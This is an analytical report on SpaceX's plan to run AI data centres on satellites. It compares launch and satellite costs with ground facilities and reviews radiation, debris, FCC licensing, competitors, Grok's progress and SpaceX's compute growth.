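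They expect the price to reach $200 around 2035 if SpaceX keeps learning at its past rate. By their estimate, the price fell by about 20 per cent each time the total mass that SpaceX had launched doubled. Starting from Falcon Heavy, which cost about $1,800 per kilogram when the total was 400 tonnes, the price after *M* tonnes should be

$$1{,}800\times 0.8^{\log_2(M/400)}$$

This reaches $200 after about 370,000 tonnes, or 1,800 Starship flights of 200 tonnes each. The current version of Starship can carry only 100.

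The curve has not predicted prices well so far. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026, according to its prospectus, and for that total the formula gives about $700 per kilogram, less than half the actual price. One likely reason is that past drops came mainly when SpaceX introduced a new rocket, and Starship isn't yet in regular service. Another is that SpaceX has little competition, so it can keep its prices up while its own costs fall.

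A second method is to add up the cost of a flight. Forethought assumes that the booster, Starship's lower stage, costs $60 million to build and the upper stage $30 million. If SpaceX uses each stage ten times and spends $5 million per flight on operations, a flight costs 6 + 3 + 5 = $14 million. With 150 tonnes on board, that is $93 per kilogram. Reusing only the booster raises the cost to $228 per kilogram, while using both stages 25 times lowers it to $51. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it has to survive the heat of re-entry without expensive repairs. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that AI satellites "at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling".

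These are SpaceX's own costs, and its customers would pay more. Google's paper estimates that with ten reuses SpaceX might spend $60 per kilogram and charge nearly $250. At 41.4 kilograms per kilowatt, a rival buying launches from SpaceX would pay about $7,900 more for each kilowatt, nearly a third of the price of the chips. At SpaceX's planned 10 kilograms the difference would be only $1,900, so SpaceX's advantage over Google in orbit would be greater if its satellites turned out heavier than planned.

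### Why orbit costs four times as much today

The estimate of more than four times comes from a model by Nishball and colleagues of a small system with 16 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which draws 30.5 kilowatts. They calculated the cost of running one chip for an hour if the system went into service in 2026:

| Dollars per chip per hour | Orbit | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers and network | 2.00 | 1.81 |
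| Satellite and launch, or building | 6.29 | 0.36 |
| Operations, including power | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Total | 8.64 | 2.37 |
| Total after faults and spares | 10.91 | 2.49 |

The last row allows for the fact that nobody can replace chips in orbit. It is based on the assumptions that radiation makes 5 per cent of the computing time there unusable and that the owner has to send up 20 per cent more chips than it would otherwise need, so 8.64 becomes 8.64 × 1.2 ÷ 0.95 = 10.91. The ratio of the two final figures is 4.4.

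Launch is the largest single item, at $1.6 million of the $3.1 million total for the satellite and its launch. The satellite accounts for the other $1.5 million, or about $49,000 per kilowatt, which is more than the $32,000 for the chips and servers. In this model, a data centre in orbit would cost about 2.7 times as much as one on the ground even if launches were free. The price of the satellite matters nearly as much as the price of launch, though Musk talks mostly about rockets and sunlight.

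A building on the ground costs about $12,500 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, so five years of it come to $4,200. With five years of electricity at 6 cents, the total is $6,800. If a launch cost $2,000 per kilowatt, the satellite would therefore have to cost less than $4,800 per kilowatt to compete, about a tenth of SemiAnalysis's figure. (This leaves out interest, staff and spare chips, most of which would make orbit look worse.)

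Forethought is much more hopeful. It compared the cost of a gigawatt over five years, with $25.6 billion of chips in every case:

| Where the gigawatt runs | Cost over five years |
| --- | --- |
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
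| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The two studies' estimates differ mainly in the cost of the satellite. In Forethought's most cautious orbital case, everything except the chips, including launch, costs $22,600 per kilowatt. That is less than half of what SemiAnalysis allows for the satellite alone. SemiAnalysis priced a small system with present-day parts, and mass production would make it cheaper. SpaceX already builds thousands of Starlink satellites a year, but no one mass-produces AI satellites yet, so Forethought's figures are guesses about what mass production would cost.

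The possible saving is also modest. With launches at $100 per kilogram, orbit is 5 per cent cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground, and at $50 it is 18 per cent cheaper. Chips make up most of the cost wherever they run, and putting them in orbit doesn't make them cheaper. An 18 per cent saving would be valuable to a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars, but it wouldn't by itself put that company far ahead of everyone else.

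Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between these two. The consultancy BCG puts the cost of orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the ground cost today and about 1.5 times within a decade. It expects satellites to take 10 to 15 per cent of the market for AI data centres by 2040. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data-centre energy, said orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as the ground. If that figure includes the chips, which cost about the same in both places, it is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, though it may be true of a first prototype.

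The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost of a data centre, excluding chips, at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. Futurum also expects Nvidia's next systems to cost about $100 per watt. Including them brings the totals to $175 and $117, so the orbital system would cost only 1.5 times as much. More expensive chips make the satellite a smaller share of the total cost, but they also make the savings from free electricity, the original reason for going to orbit, smaller relative to that total.

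### When the costs might meet

SemiAnalysis expects data centres in orbit to match the cost of those on the ground in about 2040, more than a decade later than Musk does, although they might be only 30 per cent more expensive by the early 2030s. It also modelled an "Elon Musk" scenario, in which new data-centre construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. In that scenario, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground becomes so expensive. Forethought thinks orbital data centres could compete within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of compute before 2030.

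Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that the problem is getting electricity at all. A gigawatt of AI can support $12 to $13 billion of revenue a year, according to Nishball and colleagues, so a company should pay a lot to avoid a long wait. But at their prices, a satellite and its launch cost about $89,000 more per kilowatt than a building, which is about seven years of revenue and longer than the satellite would last. It is far cheaper to avoid the wait by building gas generators. A data centre with its own generators costs $15,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt, compared with $12,000 to $15,000 for one on the grid.

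The argument about waiting is much weaker while orbit costs several times as much as the ground. It would be a good argument if launches cost $100 per kilogram and satellites were cheap, because orbit would then cost no more than the ground and a company could choose whichever was faster. SpaceX warned investors that orbital AI "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reported. Companies routinely put such warnings in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits. The remark about Starship's reusability is more informative because it states the condition that has to hold.

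### Repairs, radiation and old chips

Between 3 and 6 per cent of the AI chips in a cluster on the ground need a technician each year. Forethought uses a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, based on a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips where hardware failed about every three hours. At that rate, a satellite would lose 38 per cent of its chips in five years, and the panels and radiators that served them would be wasted.

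SpaceX says in its prospectus that it would test the hardware hard on Earth, so that the chips most likely to fail did so before launch, and use software to move work from broken satellites to healthy ones. This should keep the service running, but the failed chips would still be lost. The loss is smaller than 38 per cent suggests, because most of the chips would work for most of the five years. On average about 80 per cent would be running, which is close to what SemiAnalysis allows for with 20 per cent of spares.

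Radiation was once the most obvious objection, and Google has done the most to answer it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues exposed a TPU and its host computer to a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran normal AI work. They expect a shielded chip in orbit to receive about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently even at 15,000, the highest dose they tried. Long-term damage so far looks manageable, at least for this chip.

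Momentary errors are a bigger worry. A single particle can flip a bit without anyone noticing, which happened about once every 17 rads in the tests and would happen about nine times a year per chip in orbit. When running a model, roughly one result in three million would be wrong, which most users would accept. But if 10,000 chips were training one model, an unnoticed error would occur about every six minutes. Google's team says the effect on training needs more study.

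Forethought expects error-correcting codes to deal with most of this. It estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, but Google's tests imply three to four. Most of the silent errors came from the processor's logic, which memory codes don't protect. Training software could check for wrong results and repeat the work, but that would slow training somewhat, so for now these errors are another reason to train on the ground.

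Chips also go out of date. A building on the ground can house three generations of them in 15 years, whereas a satellite keeps the chips it was launched with. SemiAnalysis assumes that, from 2032, repair robots will allow satellites to last ten years, but unless robots could also swap the chips, such a satellite would spend its last years running very old ones. SpaceX argues that it can start using new chips sooner than rivals who are waiting for power. That would let it use the chips when they are worth most, provided that it can build and launch the satellites quickly enough.

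### Debris and the night sky

Debris has not been a serious problem for SpaceX so far. Forethought counts no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flights. The satellites steer themselves out of the way, and did so more than 1,000 times a day in 2025.

Forethought's conclusion that the risk to each satellite doesn't grow as companies add more of them seems too optimistic, because each new satellite is one more object for the others to avoid. Even if the number of manoeuvres per satellite stayed the same, a million satellites would together make more than one manoeuvre every second. According to SemiAnalysis, estimates of how many satellites low orbit can hold range from about 100,000 to over a million, so SpaceX's plan is near or above the top of that range. Many of its satellites would also share the sun-synchronous orbits, which already contain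 a lot of debris.

A bad collision could start a chain reaction, in which fragments hit other satellites and create more fragments. A hostile state could also start one on purpose. At 500 kilometres the thin air drags debris down within years, but near the top of SpaceX's altitude range debris can stay up for centuries. Forethought thinks that model weights would be harder to steal from orbit than from a building, but that the satellites would be easier to destroy.

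Astronomers object to the light the satellites would reflect. "Data centers in space would be visible from everybody's backyard," one expert told CBS News, in *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026). Satellites that are nearly always in sunlight can reflect it towards places where it is already dark, and AI1 is wider than a jumbo jet. SpaceX says it can turn the satellites to make them dimmer. In an orbit above the line between day and night, panels that face the Sun are edge-on to people directly below, who would see less reflected light. But people further away would see more of the panel, and the satellite can't turn far without losing power.

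SpaceX also claims an environmental benefit, which is plausible for carbon dioxide. Forethought estimates that one Starship launch uses 4,500 tonnes of propellant, of which roughly a fifth is methane. Burning that methane would release about 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 5,000 launches. Gas power stations supplying 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground would release around 350 million tonnes every year. The comparison leaves out satellite manufacturing, soot from the rockets and the disposal of the satellites. If a million satellites each lasted five years, about 550 would burn up in the atmosphere every day.

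## Who is putting AI chips in orbit, and how far they are

By December 2026 a start-up, Google and a Chinese partnership had all put AI chips in orbit, but these totalled only a few kilowatts. SpaceX had not yet launched an AI satellite, but it was closer to being able to launch many more. In November it caught a Starship returning from orbit for the first time, and the American regulator, the FCC, gave it permission for up to a million AI satellites.

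### What has flown

Starcloud, a start-up that wants to dock 40-megawatt modules together in orbit, launched its first satellite in November 2025 on a SpaceX Falcon 9. The satellite weighed about 60 kilograms and carried one Nvidia H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. Starcloud said that the chip had run Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, and had trained NanoGPT, a tiny model used mostly for teaching, on the works of Shakespeare. On the ground, one H100 can do such training in minutes. The flight showed that an ordinary data-centre chip can survive a launch and work in orbit, but it provided little evidence about cost.

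Google followed on 1 October 2026, ahead of the 2027 date given in press reports at the start of the year. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced that Google had built the satellite with Planet, which photographs the Earth from space, and that the satellite had shared a SpaceX rocket with other customers' satellites. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the satellite has four TPUs and about a kilowatt of solar power.

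The TPUs are to answer simple queries with a version of Gemma, but only for 15 minutes at a time, because the satellite can't get rid of heat fast enough to run them for longer. Beals, who leads the project, said that the radiators were among the heaviest parts on board. So cooling already limits a satellite with one kilowatt, and SpaceX's design needs to cool 150. (A bigger satellite can use pumped coolant and better radiators, so the problem needn't be 150 times as bad.)

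Beals called the flight "a very minimal test". Google wants it to last a year and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, which its design depends on. At the end of October, Rojas still described the TPU tests as upcoming. According to Rogers, Musk told Ron Baron a week later that, to the best of his knowledge, the Nvidia and Google chips were both "working fine in space".

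The Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab started before either of them. In May 2025 they launched the first twelve satellites of what they call the Three-Body Computing Constellation, on a Chinese rocket. Each satellite can do up to 744 trillion operations a second. At that speed, twelve would do about 8,900 trillion, but the partners gave the total as 5,000 trillion, so perhaps some of the satellites are weaker. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion of the simple 8-bit operations that manufacturers usually quote, so the twelve satellites together match between two and five H100s. The satellites exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second, about as fast as Starlink satellites do.

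These satellites carry an 8-billion-parameter model that analyses pictures of the Earth, so only the results need to be sent to the ground. That can make sense even if computing in orbit is expensive, because the pictures are taken there and sending them all down is slow. But it doesn't test Musk's plan to do ordinary data-centre work in orbit, and neither do the other two projects so far.

The amount of AI hardware in orbit is therefore very small. If the Chinese satellites are about as efficient as an H100, they use two or three kilowatts for computing. Adding Starcloud's chip and Google's kilowatt brings the total to no more than about five kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre on the ground uses about 200,000 times as much power. Other satellites carry small processors, but even if they raised the total tenfold, the data centre would still use about 20,000 times as much.

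### Starmind's design

SpaceX's planned AI satellites are called Starmind, and the first version is AI1. Nvidia makes the computer, which it presented on 1 December 2026 as Kyber Galaxy, and said the two companies had designed it together. The computer is a space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack Nvidia sells for data centres on the ground.

*Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system with 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. It weighs about half a tonne, a third as much as the rack on the ground. Nvidia removed the cables, chose materials that don't give off gas in a vacuum and designed the computer to recover when a particle flips a bit. SpaceX supplies everything else, including the solar panels, cooling, communications and launch.

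Nvidia's fast links join all 72 chips, so even a very large model could probably run on one satellite, without fast connections to others.

The satellite's weight looks harder to achieve. SpaceX plans for 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which allows 1.5 tonnes for a 150-kilowatt satellite. The computer takes 500 kilograms, and a radiator would take another 420 to 860, based on Forethought's estimates of carbon fibre's performance. That leaves 140 to 580 kilograms for around 370 square metres of solar panels, the frame, the engines, the lasers and a battery. Even if the panels took up all the remaining weight, they could weigh at most 1.6 kilograms per square metre. I expect the first satellites to be heavier than planned, and at today's launch prices every extra 100 kilograms costs about $150,000.

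The cooling is also tight, though possible. *Starmind AI1* (Schock 2026) gives the radiator an area of 110 square metres. At 60 °C, which Forethought thinks is the coolant's maximum temperature, a two-sided radiator of that size sheds about 138 kilowatts. If it also absorbed 200 watts per square metre from the Sun and the Earth, it would shed a net 116 kilowatts. Schock says 150 kilowatts is the panels' peak output, so the satellite may not need to run at that level for long. But a customer who pays for a 150-kilowatt computer might be able to run it steadily at only 120 kilowatts.

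### A schedule that keeps moving forward

Musk's dates usually slip. SpaceX has so far brought the date of the first Starmind launch forward:

| Occasion | First launch |
| --- | --- |
| SpaceX's share prospectus, 2026 | as early as 2028 |
| SpaceX to investors, June 2026 | late 2027 |
| Musk, August 2026 | fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Musk, 6 November 2026 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Nvidia, 1 December 2026 | 2027 |

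The dates probably differ partly because companies tend to give cautious, later dates in a prospectus, while Musk said "I'm just guessing here" when he gave the earliest one. But Nvidia has now shown the computer and also committed to 2027. A first launch that year seems plausible to me, since SpaceX already builds satellites in large numbers and doesn't need a cheap rocket to launch one AI satellite.

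SpaceX would need far more than one satellite for the forecast to come true, though. Musk told Baron that SpaceX would "start off slow", reach significant volume in 2028 and "very, very large volume" in 2029. He didn't say how many satellites that meant, and Faisal notes that the companies haven't disclosed a number or a price. One gigawatt would take about 6,700 AI1 satellites. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in 2019 and now has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, nearly all of them for Starlink. So it could manufacture enough for a gigawatt by 2029 if an AI satellite isn't much harder to build than a Starlink, but whether it could launch them depends on Starship.

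### How far Starship is from full reuse

SpaceX flew Starship four times in the first eleven months of 2026. The rocket first reached orbit on 28 September, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Earlier flights had stopped just short of orbit.

On 13 November SpaceX tried for the first time to catch both stages on one flight. The upper stage, also called Starship, released another 26 satellites and orbited the Earth 14 times. The next day it fired an engine to leave orbit, came down over the Gulf of Mexico and settled between the mechanical arms of the launch tower in Texas. SpaceX had already caught three boosters this way, but never an upper stage. Musk had told investors beforehand that success was "more likely than not", so this was one of his forecasts that came true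 on time.

SpaceX lost the booster. Xinhua wrote that it splashed down offshore, but according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026), Kate Tice of SpaceX said that its engines shut down too early and that it destroyed itself after detecting that it was out of position. SpaceX was still looking for the cause, and it was unclear when Starship would next fly or whether the company would reuse the captured ship.

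The catch demonstrated the hardest part of recovery, which falls a bit short of the full reusability SpaceX officials claimed. Full reuse means catching both stages and flying both again without months of repairs. SpaceX has flown some boosters twice, but no upper stage has gone to orbit twice. The heat shield seems to have worked well on this flight, and SpaceX should learn more about repair costs from inspecting the captured ship than it did from all the ships it lost at sea.

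If SpaceX met its weight target, a gigawatt of AI satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 flights of the current version of Starship to launch. If the satellites were as heavy as Harper's reference design, launching them would take about 414 flights. SpaceX also wants Starship for Starlink, NASA's Moon landings and Mars, so not every flight could carry AI satellites.

The Falcon 9 gives a rough idea of how long this might take. SpaceX first reused one of its boosters in 2017 and made nearly 100 Falcon flights in 2023. If SpaceX reused a Starship upper stage in 2027 and flights increased at the same rate, it would reach 100 a year in about 2033. It could well get there faster, because it now has experience and a large cargo of its own to launch, whereas for years it had to wait for customers to fill Falcon flights. But Starship is a much bigger rocket, and the Falcon's upper stage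 never had to survive re-entry. To launch very large volumes in 2029, SpaceX would have to make the increase that took six years with the Falcon in about two.

Musk hopes for a lower launch price than other optimists do. He told Baron that Starship would cut the cost of reaching orbit "by a factor of 100, or maybe more". A hundredth of today's price is $15 per kilogram, or $2.25 million for a flight carrying 150 tonnes. Forethought allows $5 million per flight for operating costs alone. Orbital data centres could work at a higher price than Musk predicts, but a plan that assumed $15 per kilogram would run a large risk of underestimating launch costs.

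### What the FCC decided

The FCC took comments on SpaceX's application until late March 2026 and approved it, with conditions, on 25 November. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may fly the satellites at heights from 500 to 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX had applied for orbits up to twice as high, where debris would stay up longer.

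The satellites have to communicate mainly by laser. They may use two radio bands to send status reports and receive commands only as a backup or in an emergency. If they interfere with another operator's signals, SpaceX has to stop transmitting until it has fixed the problem. These limits shouldn't hinder SpaceX much, because it always planned to send the AI traffic by laser to its Starlink satellites.

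SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deadlines, and got generous ones instead:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation |
| --- | --- |
| November 2033 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The FCC normally expects an operator to launch half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine, but SpaceX has twelve and fourteen years. It could miss Musk's date for the first satellite by six years and still keep its licence. The later deadlines are much harder, since it would have to add 500,000 satellites in the last two years, or nearly 700 a day. But an operator that misses such a deadline usually keeps permission for the satellites it has already launched, and even 100,000 AI1 satellites would have 15 gigawatts of power.

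Two satellite operators, Viasat and Amazon Leo, objected, as did the American Astronomical Society, which said the decision left it "disheartened and dismayed". According to Smith (2026), *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the FCC answered that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It postponed deciding whether SpaceX may, as it wants, dispose of some satellites in ways other than letting them burn up in the atmosphere.

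FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the approval as a way to stay ahead of other countries, saying that "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence" (Newsweek, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*). Because the FCC is so willing, permission is unlikely to delay Starmind, at least until it has tens of thousands of satellites.

### SpaceX and its rivals

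The Secure World Foundation, which studies how to keep space usable, lists nine companies that plan orbital data centres. Five are American and need the FCC's approval, and by late November only SpaceX had it, as Smith reports. The best-known projects are in very different positions:

| | Rocket | AI chips | Money | In orbit | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | its own | Nvidia's at first | Starlink, shareholders | none yet | first Starmind in 2027 |
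| Google | bought from SpaceX | its own | advertising | 4 TPUs | two satellites in 2027 |
| Starcloud | bought from SpaceX | Nvidia's | venture investors | 1 H100 | a larger satellite |
| Blue Origin | its own | would have to buy them | Jeff Bezos | none | FCC approval |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | Chinese | small processors | state and private | 12 satellites | up to 2,800 satellites |

Google is SpaceX's most serious rival in chips and money. It can make TPUs for orbit without relying on Nvidia, and it can start learning how they behave there from the four already in orbit. But it treats Suncatcher as research, and Rojas notes that Google hasn't said when or whether the project will become a working service. Google has little reason to hurry because it can build gigawatts of data center capacity on the ground.

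Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, is the only other American company in the table with its own launcher. In March 2026 it asked the FCC for permission to fly about 50,000 data-centre satellites, a plan it calls Project Sunrise. Its large New Glenn rocket has a reusable booster, which Blue Origin first landed in November 2025, but needs a new upper stage for every flight. Forethought estimates that throwing away the upper stage more than doubles the cost of a Starship flight, so Blue Origin would probably struggle to match Starship's price if SpaceX can reuse the whole rocket.

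SpaceX's particular advantage is that its American competitors buy launches from it. Google's and Starcloud's satellites both went up on Falcon 9 rockets. SpaceX makes a profit on every kilogram it launches for these customers, so their satellites have to be much better or cheaper than SpaceX's own to make up for that. Access to launches could matter even more than the price, because for the first few years there won't be enough Starship flights for everyone, and SpaceX can decide how many go to Starmind.

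SpaceX has sold launches to direct competitors before. Amazon bought several Falcon 9 flights for its internet satellites, which compete with Starlink and now belong to Amazon Leo, which objected to Starmind. So SpaceX may well launch large numbers of Google's AI satellites if Google pays enough. Google would get some of its money back because it has owned shares in SpaceX since 2015.

SpaceX could lose this advantage in several ways. The most obvious is that Blue Origin or another company builds a second cheap rocket, which would force SpaceX to lower its prices and let customers who had waited too long for a launch go elsewhere. A government could also require SpaceX to sell launches to rivals on the same terms it gives itself, though the present FCC shows no sign of wanting that. And if Starship became as cheap as Musk hopes, SpaceX's profit on each launch might be too small a part of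 a satellite's cost to deter rivals.

Nvidia designed Kyber Galaxy with SpaceX but describes it as a reference design for partners across the space industry. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) also reports that it could go into other companies' spacecraft. Competitors such as Starcloud or Blue Origin could presumably buy the same computer. SpaceX's share of Nvidia's output will therefore depend on what it can pay, as it does on the ground, until Musk's own factory produces chips.

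SpaceX has another advantage because the orbits that stay in sunlight have limited room, and the first company to put thousands of satellites there makes them harder for everyone else to use. The FCC sets deadlines partly to stop companies from reserving frequencies they don't use, but SpaceX has only one satellite due by 2033, so it can keep its permission for years while it finds out whether Starmind makes money.

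SpaceX can't charge Chinese satellite owners for launches or make them wait, because American export rules keep their satellites off its rockets. China needs a cheap rocket of its own, and it is well behind SpaceX in building one. Two Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025 but failed to land their boosters, ten years after SpaceX first landed one. China might catch up faster than that gap suggests, because it can copy a design that works. For now, it could more easily power 100,000 AI chips on the ground, where it has plenty of electricity, than launch them.

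## Can SpaceX exceed everyone else combined?

SpaceX already carries more to orbit than everyone else combined. Musk told investors in August that its Falcon rockets carry roughly 2,500 tonnes a year and the rest of the world about 300 (SpaceX, 2026). It is far from that position in AI. At the end of September 2026 it had 1.7 gigawatts of compute, and it rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose best models are better than its own. Musk's plans for 2027 would make SpaceX one of the largest owners of AI chips, but owning more than everyone else combined would take most of Nvidia's output or a chip factory that doesn't exist yet.

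### Did Grok catch up in 2026?

"Everyone else combined" has no clear meaning for models, because nobody can add Claude's abilities to Gemini's. Musk's promise on 14 March that xAI would catch up within the year is easier to judge. Peter Wildeford had just estimated that xAI was about seven months behind the leaders.

By July SpaceX had narrowed the gap considerably. Musk announced on 28 June that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, with "performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", one of Anthropic's lines of models. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) gives its size as 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), three times as many as the Grok model that then handled most requests on X. Musk set the public release for 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked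 the new model on its index behind three of Anthropic's and ahead of everyone else's, which briefly made SpaceX the second-best developer by that measure.

Some of the improvement probably came from Cursor's records of programmers correcting AI agents, the kind of data Grok badly needed in March. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on some of this data and agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion.

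In August Grok 4.6 came close to the leaders on Artificial Analysis' index, but the leaders then improved quickly. SpaceX then released Grok 4.7, but in mid-November the top three models on the index scored between 61 and 65 and none of them was a Grok model, so the best Grok was at least four points behind first place. Grok's summer results may also have slightly overstated its ability, because Artificial Analysis didn't keep most of its tests private until October.

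The deadline for the promise is 31 December. The best remaining chance of keeping it is Grok 5, which Musk said in August "should be out before the end of this year". SpaceX planned to train it on all the data the company has produced in 25 years, and Musk thought this would make Grok "by far the best engineer". The data may well help Grok design rockets, but it is less obvious that it would help with law, biology or ordinary software. Grok 5 would also have to match Fable 5.2 within weeks of its release.

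Musk seemed to expect the big improvement later. SpaceX plans to finish a training cluster with 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin units by the end of June 2027, according to a Chinese account of its October earnings call, 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Musk said the cluster would help Grok become possibly the best model, or at least a very competitive one. That is a modest hope for mid-2027, given that he had promised to catch up by the end of 2026. He has already kept that promise if coming second on one index in July counts, but he will probably miss it if he meant drawing level with the leaders and staying there.

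### SpaceX's compute on the ground

SpaceX reports what it calls nameplate compute, which is the number of chips it has installed times the power each one draws along with its server. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter, points out that this leaves out cooling and power losses and that the auditors don't check it. The figures still show how fast SpaceX is growing:

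| Date | Nameplate compute (GW) |
| --- | --- |
| 30 June 2025 | 0.4 |
| 30 September 2025 | 0.6 |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 |
| End of 2026 (Musk's forecast) | 2.5 to 3 |
| End of 2027 (Musk's forecast) | 13 or more |

SpaceX's compute grew 3.5-fold in the year to June and 2.8-fold in the year to September. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so SpaceX has roughly kept pace with everyone else. It has probably gained a little, because its growth is measured in gigawatts while Epoch measures computing capacity, and newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. But if SpaceX only keeps pace, its share will not rise to more than half of the total.

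Musk's forecast for 2027 would change that. In August he expected SpaceX to be nearer 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) reported that by October he thought it could add about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027 alone. He also saw a small chance of passing 20 in total. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to build more than eight times as fast to add 10 in a year.

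SpaceX has already planned part of that increase. Musk said it would install about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors a month for the rest of 2026 and keep up that pace in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that each draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so SpaceX would add about 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts a month, or 3.4 to 4.8 gigawatts over the whole of 2027. The Vera Rubin chips it will mostly install in 2027 use more power each, but at the 2.1 kilowatts per chip that Starmind's design allows, the total would be only about 5 gigawatts. SpaceX would therefore have to double its planned pace during the year to achieve the full increase.

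Staffing is one constraint. SpaceX has offered employees 20 per cent extra pay for six-week assignments at its sites in and around Memphis, according to a Business Insider report cited by EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Musk says he often spends four days a week there. He wants to build far more power and cooling than SpaceX needs, so that power shortages don't delay the chips. In August the target was 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027, but he expected to reach about 15 because perhaps a quarter of the projects would run late. Allowing for delays makes this forecast more sensible than his usual ones.

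Musk has given different accounts of what limits the industry. In August he said the limiting factor was memory, whose output grows about 20 per cent a year while demand grows 200 per cent or more. By October he thought power, cooling and infrastructure were a tighter constraint than chips. The difference matters for SpaceX because a company that builds faster than its competitors can pull ahead when buildings and power plants are scarce. If memory is scarce, SpaceX has to outbid Amazon, Google and Microsoft for it, and its skill at building gives it much less of an advantage.

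### Can it get enough chips?

SpaceX said in August that it would build exclusively on Nvidia's chips. Musk expected to receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's processors in 2027. This is plausible because SpaceX has money and a close relationship with Nvidia.

But exceeding everyone else combined would be much harder. If Nvidia's share of new compute is about 60 per cent, like its share of existing compute, SpaceX would have to buy about five-sixths of Nvidia's output to get half of the world's new compute. Nvidia would be foolish to agree, because it would lose nearly all its other large customers and depend on a buyer who is planning to make his own chips.

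Even if everything Musk forecasts for 2027 happened, SpaceX would add well under half of the world's new AI compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the chips for his plan would cost between 29 and 58 per cent of Nvidia's current annual revenue. Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16 per cent of that revenue. With Nvidia supplying 60 per cent of new compute, SpaceX would get roughly 17 to 35 per cent of what the world adds, and less if Nvidia's sales keep growing.

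That leaves Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory. On the October call, SpaceX said it expected Terafab to produce chips in volume in 2028. In February, Musk had allowed five years for this. He may have found a way to shorten that, but beating the usual schedule by more than two years would be remarkable for a first attempt.

### How much compute the claim requires

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November that data centres would go from about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030. It attributed about three-quarters of the increase to AI facilities. Spread evenly over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is

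$$\frac{0.75\times(1{,}000-485)\ \text{TWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}}\approx 44\ \text{GW}$$

of extra continuous load. If SpaceX's computers are part of the 44 gigawatts, it needs more than 22 to exceed everyone else combined. If they come on top, which is the natural way to count satellites that use no electricity on Earth, it needs more than 44. These figures leave out the AI data centres that were already running in 2025, so the true bar is somewhat higher.

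The Europe 2031 forecast implies a far larger total, about 420 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031. The two forecasts set very different bars:

| Forecast for everyone's AI | SpaceX needs, if inside the total | SpaceX needs, if on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA: 44 GW added by 2030 | over 22 GW | over 44 GW |
| Europe 2031: about 420 GW in 2031 | over 210 GW | over 420 GW |

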